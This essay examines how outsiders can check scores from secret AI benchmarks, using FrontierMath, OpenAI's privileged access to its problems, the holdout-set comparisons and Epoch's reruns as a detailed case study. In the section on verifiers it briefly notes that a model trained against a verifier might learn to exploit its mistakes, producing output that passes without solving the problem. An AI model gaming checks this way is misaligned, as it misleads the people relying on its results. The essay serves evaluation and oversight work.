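# Third-party verification of scores from private AI evaluation suites

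## What an outsider must take on trust when a test is secret

Developers measure AI models with evaluations, which are sets of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the model succeeded. The scores appear in product launches, safety reports and arguments about how fast the field is moving. The owners of many evaluations publish scores but keep the tasks secret, so a reader who doubts a score can't rerun the test. Third-party verification means that someone other than the party that reported the score tries to check it anyway.

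Suppose a company announces that its new model solved 25 of 40 tasks, or 62.5 percent, in an unpublished suite of AI research problems. One task might give the model a slow training program and ask for a faster one. Another might ask it to reproduce a paper's main result from the paper's code. Announcements like this are common.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, marks the result. The model attempts the tasks inside a harness, which consists of the software, tools, prompts and limits it works with. Engineers also call part of the harness a scaffold. The score reflects both the model and the harness, so the same model can score differently in a different harness.

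Someone who has only the announcement to go on cannot check seven things:

1. That the tasks and answer keys are sound. A task may be impossible as written, or its key may be wrong.
2. That the tasks measure what the suite's name implies. Forty exercises in speeding up code would be a poor test of "AI research".
3. That the model had not met the tasks or their answers before, in training or tuning. The word for this is contamination.
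4. That the model tested is the one the company names, or the one it sells.
5. Which harness, tools and budget the model had.
6. That the company did not pick the reported run from several.
7. That the scoring and the arithmetic are right.

Most of these can go wrong without anyone lying. CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published research, is a useful example because its faults were made public. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent. One of the company's researchers then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made the expected result impossible to reproduce exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95 percent. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard for the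 test, gives a similar account and declares the benchmark solved. Doubts 1, 5 and 7 (bad tasks, the harness, bad scoring) together accounted for the 53-point difference. Neither account gives a figure for each, though Princeton's wording suggests that much of the gain came from the new harness.

That error lowered the model's score, so Anthropic had a strong reason to look for it. Fewer people look for errors that raise a score, and if the suite is secret, no outsider can. Professional evaluators make similar mistakes. Anthropic mentions tasks written by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to beat it, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

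Doubt 2 concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept its makers say it measures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators define the concept in advance, justify their choice of tasks and, where possible, read the test items. A reader of the invented announcement cannot read the items because the test is secret.

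Doubt 4 concerns the identity of the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the version that does best in an outside evaluation may not be the one that sells best, so an owner could have an incentive to "swap out" one for the other between test and release. They don't accuse any company of having done this. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would disclose nothing about the model but would let outsiders tell whether two tests concerned the same one. The problem can also arise without any intent to deceive. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them stores the model's numbers at lower precision to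 save money.

Doubts 5 and 6 both concern elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. Some elicitation is necessary, since a score from a badly suited prompt is weak evidence of what the model can do. But it involves trying many prompts and settings, and someone has to decide which attempt counts. The network's guide recommends tuning on one group of tasks and reporting the score on another, and lists failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also recommends recording the settings that the tester tried and discarded. The invented company could have adjusted its harness against the same 40 tasks until the score stopped rising, and still published the same announcement.

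### Why owners withhold the tasks

The usual reason for keeping a test secret is to avoid contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this happens. Web crawlers collect published questions, and researchers who test a company's model over the internet send the company their questions, sometimes under terms that let it train on them. A survey cited in the paper estimated that 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks had leaked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the second way. That estimate is old, but tests can still leak this way wherever the terms allow it. Translations and other reworkings of a test can also cause contamination. Because no method of detecting contamination afterwards is foolproof, *TRUCE* argues for preventing it by keeping the test private.

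Secrecy protects a test from crawlers and careless outsiders, but it does much less when the test's owner also develops the model, as in the invented example. The company has the 40 tasks on its own machines, so doubt 3 depends on whether the people who train the model kept away from the tasks.

Cost is another reason to keep a test secret. Good tasks need experts to write them, and a leak can ruin the investment. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, a contract-reading test built on 510 documents. Law students labelled the contracts and experienced attorneys reviewed the labels, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, a set of around 300 hard mathematics problems. Rajore and colleagues note that companies also treat their in-house tests as a competitive asset, because a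 good private test helps them build a better model than a rival who lacks it.

Some tasks would also be dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, may contain material useful to an attacker. Bucknall and colleagues count this as one of the legitimate reasons to keep a test set closed.

The model is usually secret too. A developer that has spent tens of millions of dollars or more on training will not hand over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. The evaluator wants to run the model without revealing the questions, and the developer wants a credible score without handing over the model.

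### Public, private and semi-private sets

A private suite is a set of test tasks whose contents are not published. The tasks in a semi-private set are also unpublished, but they go to a model company's servers when the company's model takes the test. ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles, has had both a semi-private set and a fully held-out one. Bucknall and colleagues explain that OpenAI's o3 model took only the semi-private one because the company's servers would receive any questions the model answered. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes an arrangement designed to avoid this, in which NIST, the US standards institute, offers to test volunteers' models on blind data inside a sequestered environment.

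Calling a test "private" means that the public does not have its tasks. The label does not specify who does. It could be the developer, a contractor, a funder or only the test's author.

An outsider might check a score through a rerun or a full replication. A rerun is a second run of the same private tasks by someone other than the party that reported the first score. In a full replication, an independent team has the tasks, answer key, harness and model, and repeats the whole measurement. Anyone with enough computing power can attempt this with a public test and a downloadable model, but nobody outside the company can do it with the invented suite. People disagree about whether a score that outsiders can't replicate meets scientific norms, and the norms are unsettled in this field. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices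 for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### How much of 25 out of 40 is chance

Suppose all seven doubts turned out to be groundless. The score would still be uncertain, because 40 tasks are not many. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of tasks that its authors might have written. What one wants to know is the model's success rate on the pool, and the test gives an estimate. If the tasks are independent and each is simply solved or not, the standard error of the estimate, meaning its typical distance from the true rate, is

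$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share solved and $n$ the number of tasks. For the invented company:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.625 \times 0.375}{40}} \approx 0.077$$

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 15 points in this case, to each side. The company's 62.5 percent is therefore compatible with a true score from about 47 to 78 percent. The company would need four times as many tasks to halve the margin.

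Even this margin of error is slightly too narrow for small tests. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of evaluations with known true success rates and found that, with 100 tasks, 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula also fails when a model gets every task right or every task wrong. A model that solves 40 out of 40 gets a standard error of zero, as if it could never fail. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better with small numbers. For 25 out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 47 to 76 percent, close to the standard result. For 40 out of 40, it runs from 91 to 100 percent, which is more sensible than a margin of zero.

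The bigger worry is the assumption that the tasks are independent. Tasks often share a source, such as a codebase or template, and a model that solves one task from a source will tend to solve the others. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, using the results of 129 systems. Scores on 40 tasks drawn at random varied with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. When the 40 tasks came from just two repositories, 20 from each, the standard deviation rose to 9.0 points, making the scores about as precise as those from 26 random tasks. The effect is much larger when tasks are near-copies. On a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates, the standard deviation was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points for 100 problems from 10 templates.

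The textbook correction multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is the number of tasks per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same source. Qiu found that a careful forecast must also account for other details of how the tasks were drawn. An outsider knows none of these things about a secret suite, so the 15 points are closer to a best case than to an estimate.

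We can also make a rough estimate of how much chance contributes to doubt 6, the choice among several runs. Miller separates the variance that comes from which tasks are in the test from the variance that comes from how the model happens to do on them. Only the second kind affects the score when a company reruns the same 40 tasks. In his worked example, where the model's chance of solving each task is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second kind makes up two thirds of the variance. On that assumption, repeated runs of a 40-task suite would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, and the best of five would on average beat the model's own mean by about 7.5 points, or three tasks. A company could therefore report 25 solved tasks for a model that usually solves 22. Averaging the five runs instead would cut the variance of the estimate by about half compared with a single run.

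### The checks that people have tried

The owner of a test can hide part of it, called a holdout set, from a company that can see the rest, and compare the model's scores on the two parts. The owner can also rerun the private tasks itself instead of relying on the developer's figure, sometimes with an outside panel overseeing the procedure. Some owners publish a few sample tasks so that readers can judge what the withheld ones are like. Developers have let vetted outside reviewers read unpublished tasks, results or evidence under an access agreement, which also sets out what the reviewers may publish. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States test some models before public release (pre-deployment testing). In 2026 a pilot project tried a double-blind run, in which the evaluator does not get the model and the developer does not get the questions in advance. It relied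 on encryption and on a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read.

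## FrontierMath: OpenAI's funding, its access to the problems, and the holdout set

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the progress of AI, announced FrontierMath, its private suite of mathematics problems, in November 2024. The best models then solved no more than 2 percent. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model and claimed that it solved 25.2 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark the same day, adding a footnote that thanked OpenAI for its support. Epoch had not publicly mentioned the company's role before.

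OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath problems and owned them, and it already had many of the solutions when it tested o3 in-house. Readers had assumed that no AI company could see the test. Because OpenAI, which held the record score, could see much of it, contamination became the main doubt about that score.

### How the arrangement came out

In January 2025, one of Epoch's contractors complained about this on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. The complaint was mostly about the mathematicians who wrote the problems. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Many didn't know that OpenAI was involved, even after the o3 announcement. Epoch had paid them roughly $300 to $1,000 to contribute problems, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a retrospective on the affair.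 A mathematician who would accept that fee from a research institute might well refuse it, or ask for more, if they knew an AI developer would own the problem.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. Meyer (2025) reported his reply in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, published in Fortune on 21 January. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, and confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch had a holdout set, unseen by OpenAI, with which it could independently verify the company's results.

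Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, gave a different account of the holdout set on Reddit, in a reply that the economist Paul Romer quotes in full in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. Glazer thought OpenAI's score was legitimate, but he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation. He said Epoch was still developing the holdout set for that evaluation, so the safeguard Besiroglu had cited was not finished.

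By 24 January Epoch AI had published a fuller statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which again corrected the earlier accounts. Epoch was "finalizing" a holdout set of 50 problems and would give OpenAI the problem statements but not the solutions. Within about a week, readers had heard first that a holdout set existed and OpenAI had not seen it, then that one was in development and OpenAI would not see it, and finally that one was in development and OpenAI would receive its questions. Two days after the date of the archived copy of the clarification that Romer links to, a commentator defending Epoch was still writing that OpenAI had never seen the holdout problems.

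### What OpenAI had bought

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them, including the 50 in the planned holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It says it asked before the November launch and got permission ahead of the o3 announcement. But the agreement allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch concedes that many of them didn't know, and that it should have told them more systematically. Besiroglu's explanation therefore accounts for why Epoch didn't name OpenAI, but not for why many contributors didn't know there was a corporate sponsor.

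The promise not to train on the problems was verbal, and it didn't cover other ways of using them. A developer produces many versions of a model, and if it keeps the ones that do best on FrontierMath, it will end up with a model suited to FrontierMath even though none of the problems entered the training data. It could also write new training problems that resemble the ones it has. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, had such uses in mind when he told Fortune that OpenAI should disclose how far it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material.

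OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about this when Meyer published his article, but Nat McAleese, who worked at OpenAI, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This goes well beyond the promise Besiroglu described, because it would rule out using the data to choose between versions of a model as well as to train one. Outsiders have no way to check the claim.

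### Reasons to believe OpenAI, and reasons not to

Jason Rute (2025), an AI researcher who acknowledged his own conflicts of interest, defended OpenAI in a chat forum for users of Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. He wrote that people had loosely trusted OpenAI and Google for years when the companies said they tried not to train on benchmarks such as MATH or the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. He asked why early access to FrontierMath should suddenly end that trust. He expected the o3 result to more or less hold up under scrutiny, and he thought Epoch was sincerely trying to correct its mistake.

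A company could be tempted to cheat on a public benchmark too, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but access to the two benchmarks differed. Every developer can read MATH, everyone knows this, and outsiders can rerun the test or write variants of its questions to check whether a model has merely memorised them. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath while its rivals did not, and the public believed that nobody did.

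Glazer also argued that OpenAI's internal results could be trusted because it had no incentive to lie about them. Romer thinks this is naive. He argues that reputation keeps scientists honest because a lie ends a career when it comes out. In a winner-take-all market, though, a lie only has to last until the company has an unbeatable lead, because customers then have nobody else to turn to. I find it hard to see how Glazer's claim could be literally true, because OpenAI used the o3 score in its marketing and so plainly gained from a high number. But Romer has shown only that a company might have a motive to lie. He also wrongly predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch later ran o3 itself and got a different result from OpenAI's.

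The dates are weak evidence in OpenAI's favor. In the notes to its results page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI says OpenAI's own figures came from a 180-problem version dated 26 November 2024. That was less than four weeks before the o3 presentation, which left little time to build a model around the set. OpenAI may have had some of the problems earlier, though.

There are also reasons to defend Epoch AI's decision to take the money. Hard, original problems are expensive, and Epoch says it approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI. It also kept the right to publish results for any model, which is important for an evaluator that depends on a sponsor. But Epoch could have done all of this and still kept the contributors informed.

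### Hiding the solutions but not the questions

If a company has gained from seeing part of a test, its model should score higher on that part than on an equally hard holdout set. The 50-problem set would hide only the solutions from OpenAI. This would prevent the crudest kinds of contamination, such as training a model on Epoch's worked solutions or marking its attempts against Epoch's answer key.

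Romer objects that OpenAI could hire other mathematicians to solve any problem that Epoch's mathematicians can solve. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the harder ones several days. At the fees Epoch paid its contributors, 50 problems would cost between $15,000 and $50,000. Even if solving them cost several times as much, a large AI company could easily afford it. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI did this. But if the holdout set works only as long as OpenAI chooses not to prepare for it, outsiders still have to trust OpenAI.

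The comparison is also less reliable if a company works through all the statements it has, both those with Epoch's solutions and those without. Its model's scores will rise on both parts, so the gap between them may stay close to zero and look like a clean result.

Epoch eventually completed a set of this kind. FrontierMath's original 300 problems are now called Tiers 1–3, and Epoch has published 10 of them as examples, leaving 290 private. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 statements and the solutions to 237. Epoch withholds the other 53 solutions.

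### Hiding the questions as well

OpenAI later commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of 50 research-level problems, two of which are public. OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20. This answers Romer's objection, because OpenAI can't hire mathematicians to solve problems it hasn't seen.

The protection weakens once testing begins. Epoch tested two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, by entering the problems on the ChatGPT website. This made the 20 held-out problems semi-private, because OpenAI's servers had received the statements, though not the solutions. What happened to the statements afterwards depended on OpenAI's rules and on whether its staff followed them. Epoch avoided this risk with at least one other company, DeepSeek, by running its V3.2 model on the servers of a separate firm, Fireworks, "for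 data security". Epoch can do this only with models whose weights are available for others to run.

The two holdout sets can test whether a model is familiar with particular problems, but they can't detect or correct for better preparation for FrontierMath in general. OpenAI has 265 FrontierMath problems with full solutions, 237 from Tiers 1–3 and 28 from Tier 4, while other developers have the 12 public ones. A model tuned on those 265 problems could also improve on the held-out ones, because the same project produced both. The gap between its scores on the two sets would stay small, while OpenAI's scores rose relative to those of its competitors. It is not known whether OpenAI has used the problems this way.

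### GPT-5.2 Pro's split result

In January 2026, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro on the 48 private Tier 4 problems. The model solved 15 (31 percent), up from the previous record of 19 percent. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had (18 percent) and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had held out (50 percent). Epoch concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model did better on problems its developer could study.

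The gap is 32 points, and it runs in the opposite direction from the one that contamination would produce. To judge whether chance could explain it, we need the standard error of a difference between two success rates. If $p$ is the share solved overall and the two parts have $n_1$ and $n_2$ problems, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

For GPT-5.2 Pro, with $p = 15/48 = 0.3125$:

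$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{0.3125 \times 0.6875 \times \left(\frac{1}{28}+\frac{1}{20}\right)} \approx 0.136$$

By the usual standard, a gap is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 27 points here. The threshold is highest for a model that solves half of the problems, where the standard error is 0.146 and the threshold is 29 points. As a rule of thumb, only gaps of roughly 29 points or more on this split deserve attention.

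The observed gap passes that mark. The formula is only approximate for samples this small, but Fisher's exact test, which counts all the ways 15 solved problems could fall across the two parts, gives a probability of about 3 percent that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. That evidence is not overwhelming. If GPT-5.2 Pro had solved eight held-out problems instead of ten, the gap would have been 22 points, well within what chance could produce. Epoch also corrected faults in two of the problems during the evaluation and credited GPT-5.2 Pro with both.

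Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, and contamination would push the other way. The obvious explanation is that the 20 held-out problems were easier for this model than the other 28. They may have come from fields in which it is stronger, or more of them may have allowed a shortcut. Faulty problems may also have contributed, since Epoch's later audit found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and these may not have been spread evenly between the two sets. If Epoch had split the problems at random, a result this lopsided would occur about 3 times in 100, so either the draw was unlucky or the split wasn't random.

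Because the two sets of problems differ in difficulty, comparing their scores can hide over-fitting as well as falsely suggest it. Suppose that GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved only 2 of the 28 problems open to OpenAI without any help, and that OpenAI's access let it solve 3 more. It would then have scored 5 of 28 on those problems and 10 of 20 on the holdout set, exactly as Epoch found. Epoch's statement that the test yielded no evidence of over-fitting is accurate, but the test doesn't show that there was none.

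Even if the two parts were equally hard, the test would reliably detect only large advantages. A gap of 29 percentage points on 28 problems amounts to eight problems, so a model that had improper help on four or five would usually pass. If the true advantage were 29 points, the test would miss it about half the time. The advantage would have to be about 41 points for the test to catch it four times out of five.

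I think the model's score on the open part rules out memorisation of the solutions. OpenAI had the solutions to all 28 of those problems, and its model failed on 23. A model that had memorised the solutions would have solved nearly all of them. This argument doesn't depend on a holdout set or on any assumption about difficulty. It also lends some support to o3's score of 25.2 percent, because OpenAI already had many of the solutions at the time, and wholesale training on them should have produced a far higher score. Subtler uses of the solutions, such as choosing between versions of a model, remain possible in both cases.

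Two other OpenAI models also did better on the held-out problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once in two runs, five of them held-out. That is 11 percent of the open problems and 25 percent of the held-out ones. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the open problems and 55 percent of the held-out ones. These results add less evidence than they seem to, because the problems are the same each time and later models tend to solve what earlier ones solved. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 Tier 4 problems that any model had solved before it. If the held-out problems are easier, every model will do better on them.

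Epoch AI describes GPT-5.4 Pro's 30-point gap as not statistically significant, but the case is borderline. By the formula above, the gap is 2.1 standard errors, just past the threshold for significance. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07, which supports Epoch's description.

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52 percent on the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent on the 53 whose solutions it did not have. Contamination would produce a gap in this direction. With these sample sizes, however, the standard error is 7.6 points, so a gap has to reach 15 points to stand out from chance, and a gap of 10 points or more in either direction would occur by chance about one time in five. A real 10-point advantage, about 24 of the 237 problems, would still matter to anyone comparing two companies' scores, and this test would usually fail to detect it.

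### Using other companies' models to correct for difficulty

There is a way to separate difficulty from access. Models from Google, Anthropic or xAI can take the same problems, and their developers have no privileged access to either part. If the held-out problems are simply easier, those models should do better on them too. One can then subtract the other model's gap from that of OpenAI's model:

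$$D = (A_{\text{open}} - A_{\text{held}}) - (B_{\text{open}} - B_{\text{held}})$$

$A$ stands for the success rates of OpenAI's model and $B$ for those of the other company's model. If the same problems are hard for both models, the difference in difficulty cancels out, and $D$ estimates how much the access raised the success rate of OpenAI's model.

Suppose that another company's model also solves 15 of the 48 problems. If it solves 5 of the open ones and 10 of the held-out ones, as GPT-5.2 Pro did, $D$ is zero and difficulty explains the whole gap. If it solves 2 of the 28 open problems and 13 of the 20 held-out ones, it scores 58 percentage points higher on the held-out problems. GPT-5.2 Pro's gap was 32 points, so $D$ is +26, and OpenAI's model did much better on the open problems than their difficulty would suggest. That would be a reason for suspicion. The published figures for GPT-5.2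 Pro are equally compatible with both cases.

The correction adds noise of its own, because the second model's results are also subject to chance. If the two models' results were unrelated, the threshold for $D$ could rise to about 41 points. But the models attempt the same problems, so one can compare them problem by problem and count only the problems where exactly one of them succeeds. When the models have similar overall scores, the standard error is then roughly

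$$\mathrm{SE}_D \approx \sqrt{q\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

where $q$ is the share of problems on which they disagree. If they disagree on a fifth of the Tier 4 problems, the threshold is about 26 points. Under the same assumption it is about 13 points on Tiers 1–3. Using several other models, and running each of them several times, would give a steadier estimate of how hard each problem is, though 48 problems can never give a fine measurement.

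The other models have to solve enough problems for their scores to indicate which part is harder. Grok 4, from xAI, solved only one Tier 4 problem (2 percent), so its score is of little use here. Google's models are better suited, since Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved one problem fewer than GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro scored 19 percent. The method also assumes that different companies' models have similar strengths. If, for example, the open part contained more number theory and Google's models were weak at it, $D$ would suggest contamination where there was none. Including models from several companies reduces that risk.

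Epoch AI already has much of the data needed to compare different developers' models on the open and held-out problems. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* lists results for 52 runs of models from various developers on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3. But Epoch's posts on GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro give separate results for open and held-out problems only for OpenAI's models. Adding these for the other models would require two numbers per model and would disclose nothing about the problems.

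### What Epoch changed

In its clarification, Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public without waiting to be asked. It also said it was contacting the existing contributors individually.

Epoch AI now routinely discloses OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. The benchmark's front page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, states that OpenAI supports the project. The current results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, mentions OpenAI's exclusive access to part of the problems and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Epoch also makes disclosures about other companies. It says that xAI paid for the evaluation of Grok 4 and provided computing credits, that Epoch signed no nondisclosure agreement, and that it publishes every result regardless of how the model does. Grok 4 scored 2 percent on Tier 4 in that evaluation,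 so payment did not lead to a flattering score in at least this case.

OpenAI kept its ownership and exclusive access after the disclosure. Epoch changed those terms in a new benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it owns alone. It released a pilot version with 14 problems, supported by a grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and launched an expanded version in July 2026. The problems come from research mathematics and nobody was known to have solved them when they were released, so there is no answer key to leak. Epoch publishes the questions.

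Each problem has a verifier instead of an answer key. The verifier is a program that checks whether a proposed solution has the required properties. One problem asks for a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry. Mathematicians have failed to find one, but a computer can quickly check a candidate. Epoch keeps the verifiers private and charges for access to them. It commits in *FrontierMath*, its announcement of the pilot, to grant access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". If the verifier accepts a solution, the buyer must notify Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and the three then share the right to publish the solution.

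Having a verifier still gives a company an advantage. The company can run its model thousands of times and pick out any success automatically, or reward the model during training whenever the verifier accepts its output. Anyone else with a solution has to email it to Epoch and wait for a reply. A model trained against a verifier might also learn to exploit mistakes in it, producing output that passes the check without solving the problem. Epoch acknowledges that verifiers can accept wrong solutions, and it adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it. A confirmed solution is new mathematics however the company found it, so the company can't use privileged access to fake the result, as it could with a problem whose answer someone already knows.

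According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, OpenAI was the only company that had bought the verifiers when the expanded version launched. This time, however, its competitors knew about the verifiers and could buy them too.

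## FrontierMath: the reruns and the audit that found errors in 42 percent of problems

Epoch also checked OpenAI's FrontierMath scores by running the models itself. In early 2025 it tested o3-mini and then o3, and both scored less than half of what OpenAI had announced.

In December 2024, OpenAI reported a score of 25.2 percent for o3. It later reported that o3-mini, a smaller model, solved over 32 percent of the problems on the first attempt with high reasoning effort and a Python tool, including more than 28 percent of the hardest tier. OpenAI called these numbers provisional. Epoch tested the public version of o3-mini at its high setting and got 11 percent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported that Epoch published a result of about 10 percent for o3 on 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released the model.

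OpenAI had also published lower figures, as Epoch's Elliot Glazer pointed out in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post from early 2025. Each of the two announcements contained one score of at most 10 percent and another of at least 25. Dataconomy's *A o3 da OpenAI reivindicou 25 o teste independente diz tente 10* (2025), a news report in Portuguese, says that OpenAI's lower figure for o3 matched Epoch's result, and that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had attributed the higher one to "aggressive" settings for test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. Epoch's reruns therefore confirmed the lower scores, which few people had noticed, but could neither confirm nor refute the higher ones that made the news.

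### Why the scores differed

Epoch AI lists three possible reasons on its results page for the 15-point gap between OpenAI's o3 score and its own. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, it may have allowed more computing, or the gap may come from the problems, since OpenAI used an early set of 180 and Epoch used the 290 private problems of February 2025. The model may also have changed between December and April. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95 percent margin is about 6 points for OpenAI's score and under 4 points for Epoch's.

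The change of problems can't be the whole explanation either. OpenAI's 25.2 percent corresponds to about 45 of the 180 problems. Even if those 180 had included all ten problems that Epoch later published as examples, and o3 had solved all ten but would have failed every problem Epoch added later, it would still have solved 35 of the 290, or 12 percent, which is more than Epoch measured. The same assumptions give 17 percent for o3-mini, against a measured 11 percent. This holds only if Epoch kept the original 180 problems largely as they were, but the other assumptions all favor the change of problems as the explanation.

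There is good evidence that the released o3 was a different model from the one previewed in December. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested that preview, and according to Dataconomy it found that the public version was tuned for chat and product use and had less computing power. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the model to make it cheaper and more useful in general, as Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reported. But a later change to the model can't explain the gap for o3-mini, which was even larger, because OpenAI gave the 32 percent in that model's launch announcement. OpenAI might have tested an internal version that it never sold, and outsiders can't rule that out.

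The remaining possible explanations are the harness and the computing budget. Access to Python doesn't seem to explain much by itself, because Epoch's harness offers it too, and o3-mini scored 11 percent there. There is better evidence that more reasoning helped. Glazer obtained the transcripts of OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run and described them as extremely long, with the model often catching its own errors and backtracking until it found a solution. He was "pretty sure" that the public had no way to get that level of performance out of it. His description also counts against the suspicion that o3-mini had memorised the solutions, since a model that recalls an answer doesn't need to search for it. Readers can't check his description, because the transcripts would reveal the problems.

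Epoch's own token limit may have contributed. At the time, Epoch allowed a model 100,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) per problem. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that when a later model, GPT-5, was given ten times as many, its score rose from 25 to 29 percent, or by about twelve problems. GPT-5 had hit the old limit on only about nine problems, so part of the gain must have come from chance, or from the model using tokens less sparingly once the prompt gave it a higher limit. Even so, the four-point gain is much smaller than the 21-point gap between the two results for o3-mini. But raising a limit doesn't force a model to reason for longer, and OpenAI may have been able to make its model do so in ways its customers couldn't.

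Oddly, o3-mini did almost as well on the hardest tier as on the whole set in OpenAI's test, but in Epoch's, the same model at medium effort solved far more problems in the easiest tier than in the two above it. Longer reasoning might help most with hard problems and so narrow the gap between tiers, but that is a guess. To measure how much the harness and compute each contributed to the difference in scores, someone would have to change one and hold the other fixed. Only OpenAI could have arranged such a test, for instance by running the public o3 in its own harness with Epoch's token limit.

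The gap complicated attempts to interpret the score. Glazer had told the LessWrong author that he expected a model with 25 percent on FrontierMath to "crush" the International Mathematical Olympiad. The author, a former Olympiad silver medallist, then tried o3-mini on a Hungarian high-school competition and judged it to be about as good as the country's best eighth-grader. He suspected that the mismatch arose mainly because FrontierMath problems require a number or a similar object as the answer, whereas Olympiad problems require proofs. However, he had access only to the version that scored 11 percent.

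### How Epoch runs the test

A model taking FrontierMath submits a short Python function that takes no input and returns the answer, usually an integer or a symbolic expression. Epoch's software runs the function for at most 30 seconds and compares the output with the answer key. A match earns one point, and there is no partial credit. Lucky guesses are rare because most answers are large numbers or complicated expressions. This procedure rules out lenient marking, but it requires no proof, so a model can get credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. The scores also depend completely on the answer key being correct.

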